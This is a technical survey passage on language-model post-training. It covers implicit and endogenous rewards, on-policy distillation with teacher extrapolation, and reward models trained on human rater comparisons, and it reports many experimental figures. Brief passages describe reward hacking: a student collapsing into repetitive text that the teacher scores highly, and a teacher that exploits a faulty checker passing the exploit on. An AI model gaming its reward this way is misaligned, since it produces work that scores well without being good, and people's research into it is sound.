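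Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, argue that SFT learns the same kind of implicit reward as DPO. They start with a learner that minimizes the distance between its behavior and the demonstrator's, with a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. This is equivalent to choosing a reward and then maximizing it under the penalty. Since DPO's formula gives the best policy for each reward, they can search for a policy instead of a reward. If the distance is total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), the objective reduces to the log-likelihood plus terms they treat as constant. On this account, SFT moves the policy toward rewards that favor the demonstrations, while DPO moves it toward rewards that separate chosen answers from rejected ones.

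The derivation seems to need a further condition, because in the framework of Garg and colleagues, total variation corresponds to rewards within a fixed range, whereas a log-ratio can be arbitrarily large. Even if the two methods share a formula for the reward, the rewards contain different information, because demonstrations alone don't show that the rater prefers B.

Nothing in the SFT loss keeps the model near its starting point, because the reference model's log-probability doesn't depend on the policy and so has zero gradient. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* therefore proposes a smaller learning rate for SFT. This raised one model's win rate after a later round of DPO from 15.6% to 21.5%. A smaller learning rate can help for other reasons, though, so the gain is only weak evidence for the theory.

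### Why implicit reward models depend on wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO's implicit reward with explicit reward models. An explicit model adds one linear layer that computes a score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Both kinds started from the same language models and learned from the same comparisons with the same loss, but the implicit ones often ranked new responses less accurately.

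One proposed reason is that an implicit reward model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them, and producing them can be harder. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to learn to produce them. A model can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while its chance of producing a correct response grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ equals β, a model that solves a puzzle once in a billion attempts can become a reliable verifier and still solve it fewer than three times in a billion.

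They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model never produced a valid cycle itself, but it distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones in new networks with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model.

Their explanation is that the log-probability of a response depends on its exact tokens, and the probabilities of the possible tokens at each position sum to one. Training that makes "Yes" more likely as an opening can therefore make "Certainly" less likely, although both express agreement. Explicit models instead use internal representations, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meanings.

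To test this, they trained models to prefer four answers that agree with a statement to four that disagree. Both kinds of model learned the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones only 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training had taught the implicit models to prefer the wrong paraphrases.

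More realistic data gave a less one-sided result. The next table shows average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | New examples from the same math set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
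| Math | A different math set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Dependence on wording explains the failures on paraphrases and on the second math set, but not why implicit models trained on chat did ten points better on math and code. Razin and colleagues leave this question to future work. They also didn't test rewards from models that learned only by copying, but those rewards are log-probabilities too, so a correct answer in unusual wording can score poorly.

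### New knowledge or a sharper policy

The derivation assumed that the policy already maximizes reward plus entropy, so RL on the policy's own reward with that same objective returns the same policy. RL can change the policy only by using a different objective. The table shows how four objectives affect a perfect copy of the demonstrator. For the last one, we assume that the halfway model gives the answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

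| What RL maximizes | A | B | C | Rater's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability plus entropy | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Log-probability minus KL from the copy | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Log-probability alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Log-ratio to the halfway model minus KL from the copy | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Rewarding the log-probability makes the most likely answer even more likely, which is called sharpening. Rewarding the log-ratio instead continues the change that the second half of SFT made. Here it raises the average score slightly because C becomes rarer, but B also becomes a little rarer. With a large enough reward weight, only A would remain.

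Sharpening can still improve a model considerably. If a model solves a problem correctly 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many different wrong answers, it will be right every time if it always gives its most likely answer. But if its most likely answer is wrong, sharpening removes the correct answers.

*Generalist Reward Models* reports an improvement of this general kind. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own endogenous reward raised its average score on five math benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. In the paper's sample problem, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a clear, concise solution. The paper attributes the gain to less compounding error and proves an upper bound on the lost reward that grows with H instead of H². But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the trained policy is better, and Foster and colleagues found that a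 clone's losses often grow more slowly than H².

*Generalist Reward Models* also acknowledges two limits. A second round of training adds nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward calculated from it. Training a model on a reward calculated from the model itself may also reinforce its existing biases and factual errors.

*Beyond Imitation* argues that its method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, does more than favor answers in which the model was already confident. The method beat SFT across a range of sampling temperatures, where lower temperatures favor likely tokens more strongly. If it only sharpened each token's distribution, its advantage should be largest at temperature 1, the highest mentioned, because the SFT model's choices are most random there. Instead, its advantage was slightly smaller at that temperature. The result fits extrapolation better than plain sharpening,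 but it doesn't show that the model gained knowledge absent from the demonstrations.

Sharpening is a particular problem in writing, where there are many good answers. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, show that a policy that maximizes the average log-probability always picks the likeliest token, and they find that training this way makes text more formulaic. Their correction, TCER, adds a log-ratio between the model after SFT and the same model before it. The log-ratio counts for less when a token is already very likely:

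log π_SFT + k · (1 − π_SFT)^m · log( π_SFT / π_before ),

where k and m are positive constants. On a long-form writing benchmark, SFT scored 83.1, training on log-probability 84.5 and TCER 86.3. On literature and arts prompts, the scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8.

TCER's gains may not come entirely from the model's own probabilities, because its training also gave the model new demonstrations. It added a reference answer to each group of sampled answers, taken from examples that SFT had not used.

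Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *LC-ERD* that the endogenous reward measures how likely an argument is, not whether it is logically sound. Their method samples several solutions, keeps those that pass a final check, and rewards the model for agreeing with them. They report reasoning accuracy 8.5% to 14.2% higher than with standard endogenous rewards. The check can provide information that the model's probabilities lack.

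Another model's probabilities can do the same. *Generalist Reward Models* proposes training a small model on the endogenous reward of a larger one, which would let the small model learn from judgments it could not make itself.

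## Distillation in which the teacher scores the student

Distillation trains one model, the student, to behave like another, the teacher. The simplest version is SFT on texts that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the texts, and the teacher only calculates the probability it would have given each token. The teacher's probabilities act as a reward, as in the proposal to train a small model on a larger model's endogenous reward, but here they are measured relative to the student's own probabilities.

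### A score for every token

Training repeats four steps:

1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the answer and gives its probability for each token, given the text before it.
3. Each token gets the score log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. A policy-gradient step makes tokens with high scores more likely relative to the others.

The student's average score is minus the reverse KL divergence, so it reaches its maximum of zero when the student matches the teacher. If the teacher is the demonstrator from the three-answer example, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives each answer a third of the time, the scores are 0.59, −0.11 and −1.20. These are the same as AIRL's log-odds, but AIRL had to train a discriminator to estimate them. GAD also needs a discriminator, because its teacher supplies only text.

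*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* explains that SFT on the teacher's texts trains the student to match the teacher's choices only after text that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation also covers the situations that the student's own mistakes lead to, which reduces compounding error. But on-policy distillation doesn't score tokens that the student never tries. If the student produces the best token once in a million attempts, the teacher's preference for that token will hardly ever affect training.

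*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal et al., 2023) and *MiniLLM* (Gu et al., 2023) developed the approach for language models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) used the reverse KL at each token and replicated the Qwen3 team's finding that the method can match RL on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe this method or close variants.

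### Copying as reinforcement learning with λ = 1

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that on-policy distillation is a special case of KL-regularized RL. Let T be the teacher, π the student and ref any third model. The student maximizes E[log T − log π], averaged over its own answers. Adding and subtracting log ref gives

E[ log(T / ref) ] − KL(π ‖ ref).

This is the usual objective with log(T / ref) as the reward and a reward weight of λ = 1. At λ = 1 the choice of reference makes no difference, because it cancels. For other values of λ, the formula for the best policy gives

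π ∝ T^λ · ref^(1−λ).

The student copies the reference at λ = 0, the teacher at λ = 1, and a mix of the two in between. Above 1, it goes past the teacher in the direction from the reference to the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation and name their method ExOPD. During training, ExOPD adds (λ − 1) · log(T / ref) to each token's score.

The next table applies the formula to two teachers. The first is the demonstrator, and its reference gives all answers equally often. The second is the demonstrator after RL on the rater's scores with a reward weight of 1, and its reference is the original demonstrator. The probabilities are for A, B and C.

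| λ | Demonstrator as teacher | Average score | RL-trained teacher | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 1.20 | 0.41 / 0.56 / 0.03 | 1.54 |
| 1.25 | 0.65 / 0.28 / 0.07 | 1.21 | 0.36 / 0.62 / 0.02 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 1.17 | 0.21 / 0.78 / 0.005 | 1.78 |

When the teacher is the demonstrator, extrapolation is only sharpening, which helps very slightly at first and then does harm. When the teacher is the RL-trained policy, log(T / ref) is DPO's implicit reward, which here equals the rater's score up to a constant. Setting λ = 2 therefore gives, without any new ratings, the policy that RL would have reached with twice the reward weight.

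Raising λ past 1 helps if the teacher differs from the reference because it is better. More exactly, the average score rises as λ passes 1 if, among the teacher's own answers, those with a higher log(T / ref) tend to score higher. If the teacher differs because it produces longer answers or more stock phrases, the student will exaggerate those tendencies instead. Training the teacher with RL doesn't guarantee that the difference is an improvement, since a teacher that learned to exploit a faulty checker would pass on an exaggerated version of the exploit.

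### Students that overtake their teachers

Yang and colleagues tested ExOPD in the favorable case. They trained two teachers from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one by RL on math and one by RL on code, and then distilled both into one copy of the original model. The table shows average accuracy on four math and three code benchmarks.

| Model | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
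| Teacher for that subject | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| SFT on the teachers' texts | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| ExPO | 45.0% | 62.6% |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

ExPO extrapolates the network's weights instead of its probabilities. It did best on code, but only ExOPD beat both teachers on average. ExOPD's lead over them is small and might only mean that the teachers stopped training too early, so Yang and colleagues checked this for math with a single teacher. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher's score from 46.0% to 46.9%, while 50 steps of ExOPD produced a student that scored 48.0%.

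Their single-teacher tests also varied λ. With λ below 1, the students' accuracy and answer length were between those of the original model and the teacher. At 1.25 the students beat the teacher, but at 1.5 training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Answers kept getting longer as λ rose, possibly because the log-ratio favors longer answers.

No student outscored a much larger teacher. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7% on math, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 35.1% with SFT, 42.6% with on-policy distillation and 45.3% with ExOPD. The reference was the student's original model, so log(T / ref) included both what the teacher had learned from RL and every other difference between the large model and the small one. In another test, with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference gave better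 results, as the theory predicts.

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) separate the direction of improvement from the teacher. They add the difference between two small models' logits to the logits of a larger model, which gives a target proportional to base · (better / worse)^α, where α sets the strength of the difference. The student was an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 17.0% on math. The better small model was a 4-billion-parameter expert trained with RL, which scored 48.8%, and the worse one was the same model before RL. Distilling the expert directly brought the student to 46.5%, while adding the difference brought it to 51.8%. On code, the student improved but stayed just below the expert.

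Yu and colleagues then used two models that were both weaker than the student. One had 4 billion parameters and scored 14.9% in math, and the other had 0.6 billion and scored 1.7%. The student's score still rose from 17.0% to 23.0%. A perfect copy of either model would have scored lower than the student already did, so the gain must have come from the difference between the two models.

### Collapse into repetition

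On-policy distillation can also fail at λ = 1, where the student is supposed only to copy the teacher. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared a success with a failure on competition math problems. In the successful case, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which was produced by training the student's own initial model with RL. In the failed case, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a smaller model trained only to predict text.

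| Teacher | Student's accuracy before | After | Answers cut off at the length limit, after | Severe repetition, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B | 20.9% | 37.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.2% | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38% |

Qwen3-4B hit the limit in only 2.1% of its own answers and never repeated itself severely, but it gave high scores to students' answers that were severely repetitive. Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's answers by their average score per token. Answers with higher scores were shorter and more often correct when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher, but longer, more repetitive and almost never correct when Qwen3-4B was.

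A likely reason is that repetition is easy to predict. Once a text has repeated a sentence several times, the teacher gives another repetition a high probability, even though it would never have started the loop. If the student gives the next token a probability of 0.95 and the teacher gives it 0.99, the score is +0.04. An ordinary reasoning step scores −0.51 if the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.3. In a long loop, the few low-scoring tokens at the start hardly affect the average.

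Cui and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking. The term fits the scores, but the student would still best meet the objective by matching the teacher, which doesn't loop. The student seems to get stuck before it reaches that point, producing texts for which the teacher's scores are a poor guide to quality.

Changing which texts the teacher scores helped. When Cui and colleagues ignored answers that reached the length limit, the student's average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the answers still counted. Starting from a student that had already gone through SFT prevented the collapse and gave an accuracy of 16.4%. Using a stronger teacher without these changes did not solve the problem, as teachers with 8 and 30 billion parameters gave 10.4% and 10.5%.

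Even in the successful runs, Cui and colleagues found no sign that the student had learned to solve new problems. On 90 problems, they looked for any that the student solved only after distillation, allowing 256 attempts per problem. None remained after they gave the original student 768 more attempts at each candidate and checked the solutions by hand. The student did become more reliable on problems it could already solve before distillation. With JustRL-1.5B as teacher, its success rate rose on 91% of these problems, and the average gain across all of them was 23 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the teacher can only score what the student writes, though the experiments covered only small models and math.

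### Following the teacher only where it helps

A good teacher can also give advice that its student can't use. Suppose a problem can be solved by a hard method or an easy one. The teacher succeeds 90% of the time with the hard method. The student succeeds 10% of the time with the hard method and 50% with the easy one. If the teacher prefers the hard method, learning the first step of that method makes the student worse until it also learns the rest.

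In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of problem arises. In 512 answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter student, they replaced one token with the teacher's top choice and let the student finish. At the positions where the two models disagreed most, the replacement did not help on average. It turned a wrong answer into a right one in 9.6% of cases and a right one into a wrong one in 9.8%. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since changing any token can change the rest of the answer.

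Their method, advantage-based on-policy distillation (AOPD), multiplies the teacher's preference for a token by the token's advantage. This is the expected final reward if the student writes that token and then continues by itself, minus the expected reward if the student also chooses the token. At each position, AOPD maximizes

sum over a of T(a) · advantage(a) · log π(a).

Trying every token would take a lot of compute, so AOPD estimates the sum from the student's ordinary answers and their final rewards. If an answer succeeds, its tokens become more likely, especially those the teacher favors, and the teacher's alternatives become less likely. If the answer fails, these changes reverse.

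Suppose the student already matches the demonstrator's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Ordinary distillation then stops changing the student. AOPD with the rater's scores changes the logits by −0.12, +0.24 and −0.12, as the policy gradient did in the first example. At this point AOPD is plain RL, and the student can overtake the teacher because the reward contains information that the teacher's probabilities lack. Unlike ExOPD, AOPD therefore needs a rater or a checker.

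Sabbaghi and colleagues prove that a small enough AOPD step never lowers the expected reward, assuming exact advantages and a policy that can change freely at every position. Ordinary distillation has no such guarantee, even with a better teacher and an added RL reward. On AIME 2024, a math competition, the 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 14.7% before training, 22.3% after RL with GRPO, 32.6% after the better of two versions of on-policy distillation, and 35.0% after AOPD. But ordinary distillation scored slightly higher than AOPD on another math competition and on one code benchmark. In one biology test, AOPD left a model below its starting accuracy, though that test had only 50 questions.

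### How far to go past the teacher

Later in 2026, *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported results that conflict with those of Yang and colleagues on extrapolation without a reward. Extrapolating output probabilities left students below their RL-trained teachers on all four pairs of models tested, although each student started from its teacher's pre-RL version. One possible cause is noise, because the extra score comes from a single sampled token. That score's contribution to the variance grows with (λ − 1)², so it is 16 times as large at λ = 2 as at λ = 1.25. Li, Chen and colleagues propose extrapolating the network's internal representations instead, which avoids this sampling noise.

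*D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) describes another weakness, which is that a fixed λ moves the target much farther for some tokens than for others. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a thousand and the reference model gives it one in a million. If the two models agree on all other tokens, λ = 2 raises this token's probability to about 50%. A small error in a rare token's probability can therefore distort the target severely. If such tokens prolong the reasoning, this could also explain why the answers grow longer.

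D²-OPD sets the direction and the distance separately. The direction combines the teacher's differences from its pre-RL version and from the initial student, giving more weight to whichever model is closer to the teacher. At each position, the KL divergence from the teacher may not exceed ε, which limits the distance. With ε = 1, the rare token in the example can get at most about a quarter of the probability. The student then learns the target through the forward KL, which also raises the probability of tokens it rarely writes.

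Fang and colleagues tested three pairs of Qwen3 models on math, and the table gives average accuracy for two of them. For the first pair, ExOPD used the teacher's version before post-training as the reference. For the second, no such version was available, so ExOPD used the initial student instead.

| Method | 8-billion teacher, 4-billion student | 30-billion teacher, 8-billion student |
|---|---|---|
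| On-policy distillation | 27.6% | 38.9% |
| ExOPD, λ = 1.25 | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| D²-OPD | 47.2% | 46.3% |
| Teacher | 77.8% | 78.4% |

ExOPD improved results with the proper reference and worsened them without it. This agrees with the theory, but Yang and colleagues had found a gain with the student as reference. Their student had already been post-trained, whereas Fang and colleagues started from a raw base model, so more of the difference between their teacher and reference may have been unrelated to quality. For the first pair, raising λ to 2 reduced ExOPD's accuracy to 23.3%, below that of ordinary distillation.

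The distance limit accounts for only part of D²-OPD's lead. For the first pair, accuracy was still 42.7% after removing both the limit and a softer penalty on distance, but 34.2% after removing the extrapolation. For the second pair, loosening the limit from ε = 1 to ε = 16 raised accuracy from 43.2% to 48.5%. Differences of a point or two mean little, because each figure comes from a single training run, and ExOPD at λ = 1 scored 26.1% while ordinary distillation, which should be equivalent, scored 27.6%.

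## Reward models as imitations of human raters

In on-policy distillation, the student's scores come from another model's probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they come from a reward model that learned from people. The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. The language model writes two or more answers to a prompt.
2. A rater chooses the better one.
3. A reward model learns scores that make the raters' choices likely under the Bradley–Terry model.
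4. RL trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

Step 3 is ordinary supervised learning, and it has the same form as behavioral cloning. The situation is a prompt x with two answers, and the action is the rater's choice. The reward model r then defines a policy for choosing,

π(choose y₁ | x, y₁, y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))),

and training minimizes −E[ log π(rater's choice | x, y₁, y₂) ]. This is the cloning loss with the rater as the demonstrator. If raters prefer B to A 73% of the time and an untrained reward model scores them equally, the push on B's score is 0.73 − 0.50 = +0.23 and the push on A's is −0.23. The pushes reach zero when B's score is one point above A's.

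A reward model imitates human raters under a restriction, because all its choices have to follow from one score per answer. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but nine scores have only eight independent differences. The restriction lets the model predict choices between answers that nobody has compared, but it also prevents the model from copying some patterns of choice.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

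In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this pipeline to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors watched two clips of one to two seconds each and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they couldn't compare them. A tie counted as half a choice for each clip. A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards at its steps.

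Christiano and colleagues also modeled the raters' mistakes by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of a choice is then 0.05 plus 0.9 times the Bradley–Terry probability, so it never exceeds 95%. A strange choice can therefore be treated as a slip instead of as evidence that the two scores are close. The 10% is an assumption about how people fall short of their preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions can't be derived from behavior alone.

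The contractors needed between 30 minutes and five hours per task. They kept comparing new clips as the policy changed, which prevented it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. DAgger uses the same remedy for a cloned policy, whose own actions determine the situations it faces next. The situations a reward model has to judge depend instead on the policy it trains.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the pipeline as a general way to train agents whose goals are hard to write down. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the broad range of requests that InstructGPT handled.

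For InstructGPT, raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The pairs from one ranking are highly correlated, and a reward model trained on them in shuffled order overfitted in a single pass. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained on all pairs from a prompt together.

They also used the reward model to decide when to stop imitating. SFT began to overfit the demonstrations after one pass through the data, but they continued for 16 passes because this improved both the reward model's scores and human ratings. In turn, they used the demonstrations to set the zero point of the reward. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so they shifted all scores by a constant that made the raters' demonstrations average zero.

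### Whose choices the reward model copies

A reward model imitates the choices that a particular group of people made between pairs of responses, under particular instructions. For InstructGPT, these people were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a chat room. Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had been admitted from a waitlist that started with OpenAI employees. The raters saw each prompt but not what the customer wanted it for.

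The researchers also changed their instructions to raters during the project. They told raters to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model had therefore copied choices made by a different standard from the one used to test the resulting language model.

InstructGPT's habit of hedging may come directly from the instructions given to its raters. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed factors such as the weight of the ball. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspect that the raters therefore favored hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference. If they are right, the policy overapplied a reasonable preference.

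*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters who work under stress for long periods may also start to prefer different answers. Suppose rested raters choose the more comforting of two answers half the time and stressed raters choose it 60% of the time. If half the ratings come from stressed raters, the pooled rate is 55%, and hiring more raters under the same conditions won't bring it to 50%. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no measurements. It also notes that most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

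### How often raters and reward models agree

Ouyang and colleagues measured how often two raters chose the same answer. They also divided the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested the models on the choices of the fifth.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6% |
| Two raters hired separately for evaluation | 77.3% |
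| Reward model and the raters it learned from | 72.4% |
| Reward model and the group left out | 69.6% |

The reward model agreed with its raters about as often as they agreed with each other, and its agreement was only about three percentage points lower with raters whose choices were not in its training data. But those raters came from the same pool and followed the same instructions, so the small drop is little evidence of how well the model would match the wider public.

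Whether 72.4% is close to the best possible accuracy depends on how rater disagreement is distributed across pairs. Suppose raters are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two raters then agree about 72.5% of the time, and a perfect model, which always predicts the majority's choice, would match a single rater equally often. If every pair is instead equally controversial, the same agreement rate means that 84% of raters choose the majority's answer on each pair, so a perfect model would match a single rater 84% of the time. The reward model could therefore have improved by anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points, provided that its accuracy and the raters' agreement were measured on similar pairs. Several ratings per pair would narrow this range, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one.

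The figures for summaries are similar. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on average, ranging from about 65% to 85% depending on the rater and the difficulty of the pair. Ouyang and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with one another at the same rate. Reward models did less well on this data. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), a 1.3-billion-parameter model matched the human choice 64.8% of the time.

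### Labels that look like noise

More recently, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how many preference labels are wrong in public datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, they ran the datasets through Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and used the fraction of examples flagged as the noise share.

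| Dataset | Who labeled it | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Cleanlab can't distinguish a careless label from a deliberate one that the classifier failed to predict, so these figures are not error rates. If 48% of SHP's choices between two answers were wrong, they would be little better than coin flips, and the dataset would be nearly useless for training.

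The format of the data may explain part of the gap. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF include ratings of individual answers, while HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two answers people preferred. Pan and colleagues use labels for individual answers. If one turns each comparison into a "good" answer and a "bad" one, a mediocre answer gets labeled good when paired with a worse one and bad when paired with a better one, so the labels look inconsistent even when no rater has made a mistake.

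A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are right, either. Raters who always preferred the longer answer would be easy to predict, so Cleanlab would flag few of their choices.

Pan and colleagues propose a training method, SelectiveRM, that compares each label with the scores of similar answers and ignores the labels that fit worst. They tested it by flipping 20% of the training labels. On untouched test labels, the average squared error fell from 0.083 to 0.063 for HelpSteer and from 0.089 to 0.057 for PKU-SafeRLHF. In contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering real labels generally made reward models worse. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still helped, and leaving out raters who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve the models.

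The difference may arise because artificially flipped labels are always errors, while a real person's unusual choice may reflect a minority opinion. SelectiveRM sets the share of labels it ignores to Cleanlab's estimate, so it would discard 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF.

### One score for raters who disagree

Suppose ten raters compare the answers A, B and C, and each always chooses the answer they consider better. Six of them rank B first, A second and C third, like the rater in the original example. The other four rank A first, C second and B third. A reward model trained on all their comparisons scores A at 1.55, B at 1.24 and C at 0.

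| Pair | Raters who choose the first answer | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 40% | 58% |
| A or C | 100% | 82% |
| B or C | 60% | 78% |

The pooled scores rank A first, B second and C third. None of the ten raters holds that order, and six of them prefer B to A. With a large enough reward weight λ, a policy trained on these scores would always answer A.

This happens because the fit has to balance all three pairs. When raters compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their total wins, a voting rule called the Borda count. A wins 14 comparisons, B wins 12 and C wins 4. A might be a fair compromise, since it is nobody's last choice. But the reward model scores A above B only because the comparisons included C. If the raters had compared only A and B, B would have come out 0.41 points ahead.

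Pooling raters' preferences sometimes removes all of them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three raters with consistent preferences can produce this cycle by ranking the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. To match each two-thirds majority, a reward model would have to score the preferred answer log 2, or 0.69 points, higher than the other, so going once around the cycle would put A 2.08 points above itself. A perfect copy of the raters as a group would reproduce the cycle, but this kind of reward model cannot, and its best fit gives all three answers the same score.

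### What richer features can and can't fix

Most reward models compute the score from a network's internal features of an answer, so two answers with the same features get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's loss, beyond what even a perfect predictor of the pooled choices would have, splits into two parts:

excess loss = E[ KL(p ‖ q) ] + E[ KL(q ‖ m) ].

Here p is the share of raters who choose one answer over another, q is the average of p over all pairs with the same features, and m is the reward model's prediction. The term with p and q, the embedding loss, measures what the features leave out. The other term, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single score fits the preferences that the features capture.

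In the cycle, the conflict doesn't show up if the features don't distinguish A from C. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B and one third prefer C to B, which averages to one half, so equal scores fit this average perfectly. The loss of 0.057 for each pair of different answers is entirely embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three answers, the embedding loss is zero and the agreement cost is 0.057.

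Dong and colleagues describe a tradeoff in which richer features lower the embedding loss but can expose more cycles. In their experiments on three datasets of real preferences, the total loss was often lowest with a medium number of features. The decomposition alone doesn't seem to explain why the loss rises beyond that point. If richer features retain everything in the coarser ones, a flexible enough scoring layer can ignore the additions, so the best achievable loss can't rise. The increase probably reflects limited data, a limited scoring layer or imperfect training. More data or training can't remove the loss that comes from fitting cyclic preferences with a single score.

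### Keeping the strength and spread of preferences

Pooled choices also don't show how strongly each rater felt. If 60% of raters choose B over A, B's reward is 0.41 points higher whether every rater is nearly indifferent or the raters are split into two firmly opposed camps.

Some datasets record strength by letting raters call an answer "slightly better" or "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe how earlier work used these labels. The developers of Llama 2, for example, required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences, with gaps of 3, 2, 1 and 0 points that they chose by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the score difference into levels:

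P(level k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(threshold k − score difference))).

Suppose "about equal" covers score differences from −0.5 to 0.5, "slightly better" covers 0.5 to 2, and "much better" covers anything above 2. If B scores one point above A, the model predicts that raters will call B much better 27% of the time, slightly better 35%, about equal 20%, and worse 18%. Under a lenient test that also counts adjacent levels as correct, the model predicted the rater's level about 85% of the time on new data.

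Graded labels record how strongly one person prefers an answer, but not how much people's preferences differ. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore predict both a mean score and a standard deviation for each answer. Comparisons can't determine both values, because doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

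Their solution adds two coarse labels per answer, which record whether it exceeds a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1 and an answer's scores follow a bell curve. If the answer exceeds the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time, its scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it instead exceeds the low threshold 98% of the time, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is only about 0.5.

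Fang, Han and colleagues report better reward models and policies on four datasets in which raters disagree. But existing datasets rarely contain threshold labels, so the researchers created these labels from the scores of other reward models or of language models acting as judges. The estimated spread therefore depends partly on those models and isn't a direct measurement of human disagreement.

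### Imitation one level up

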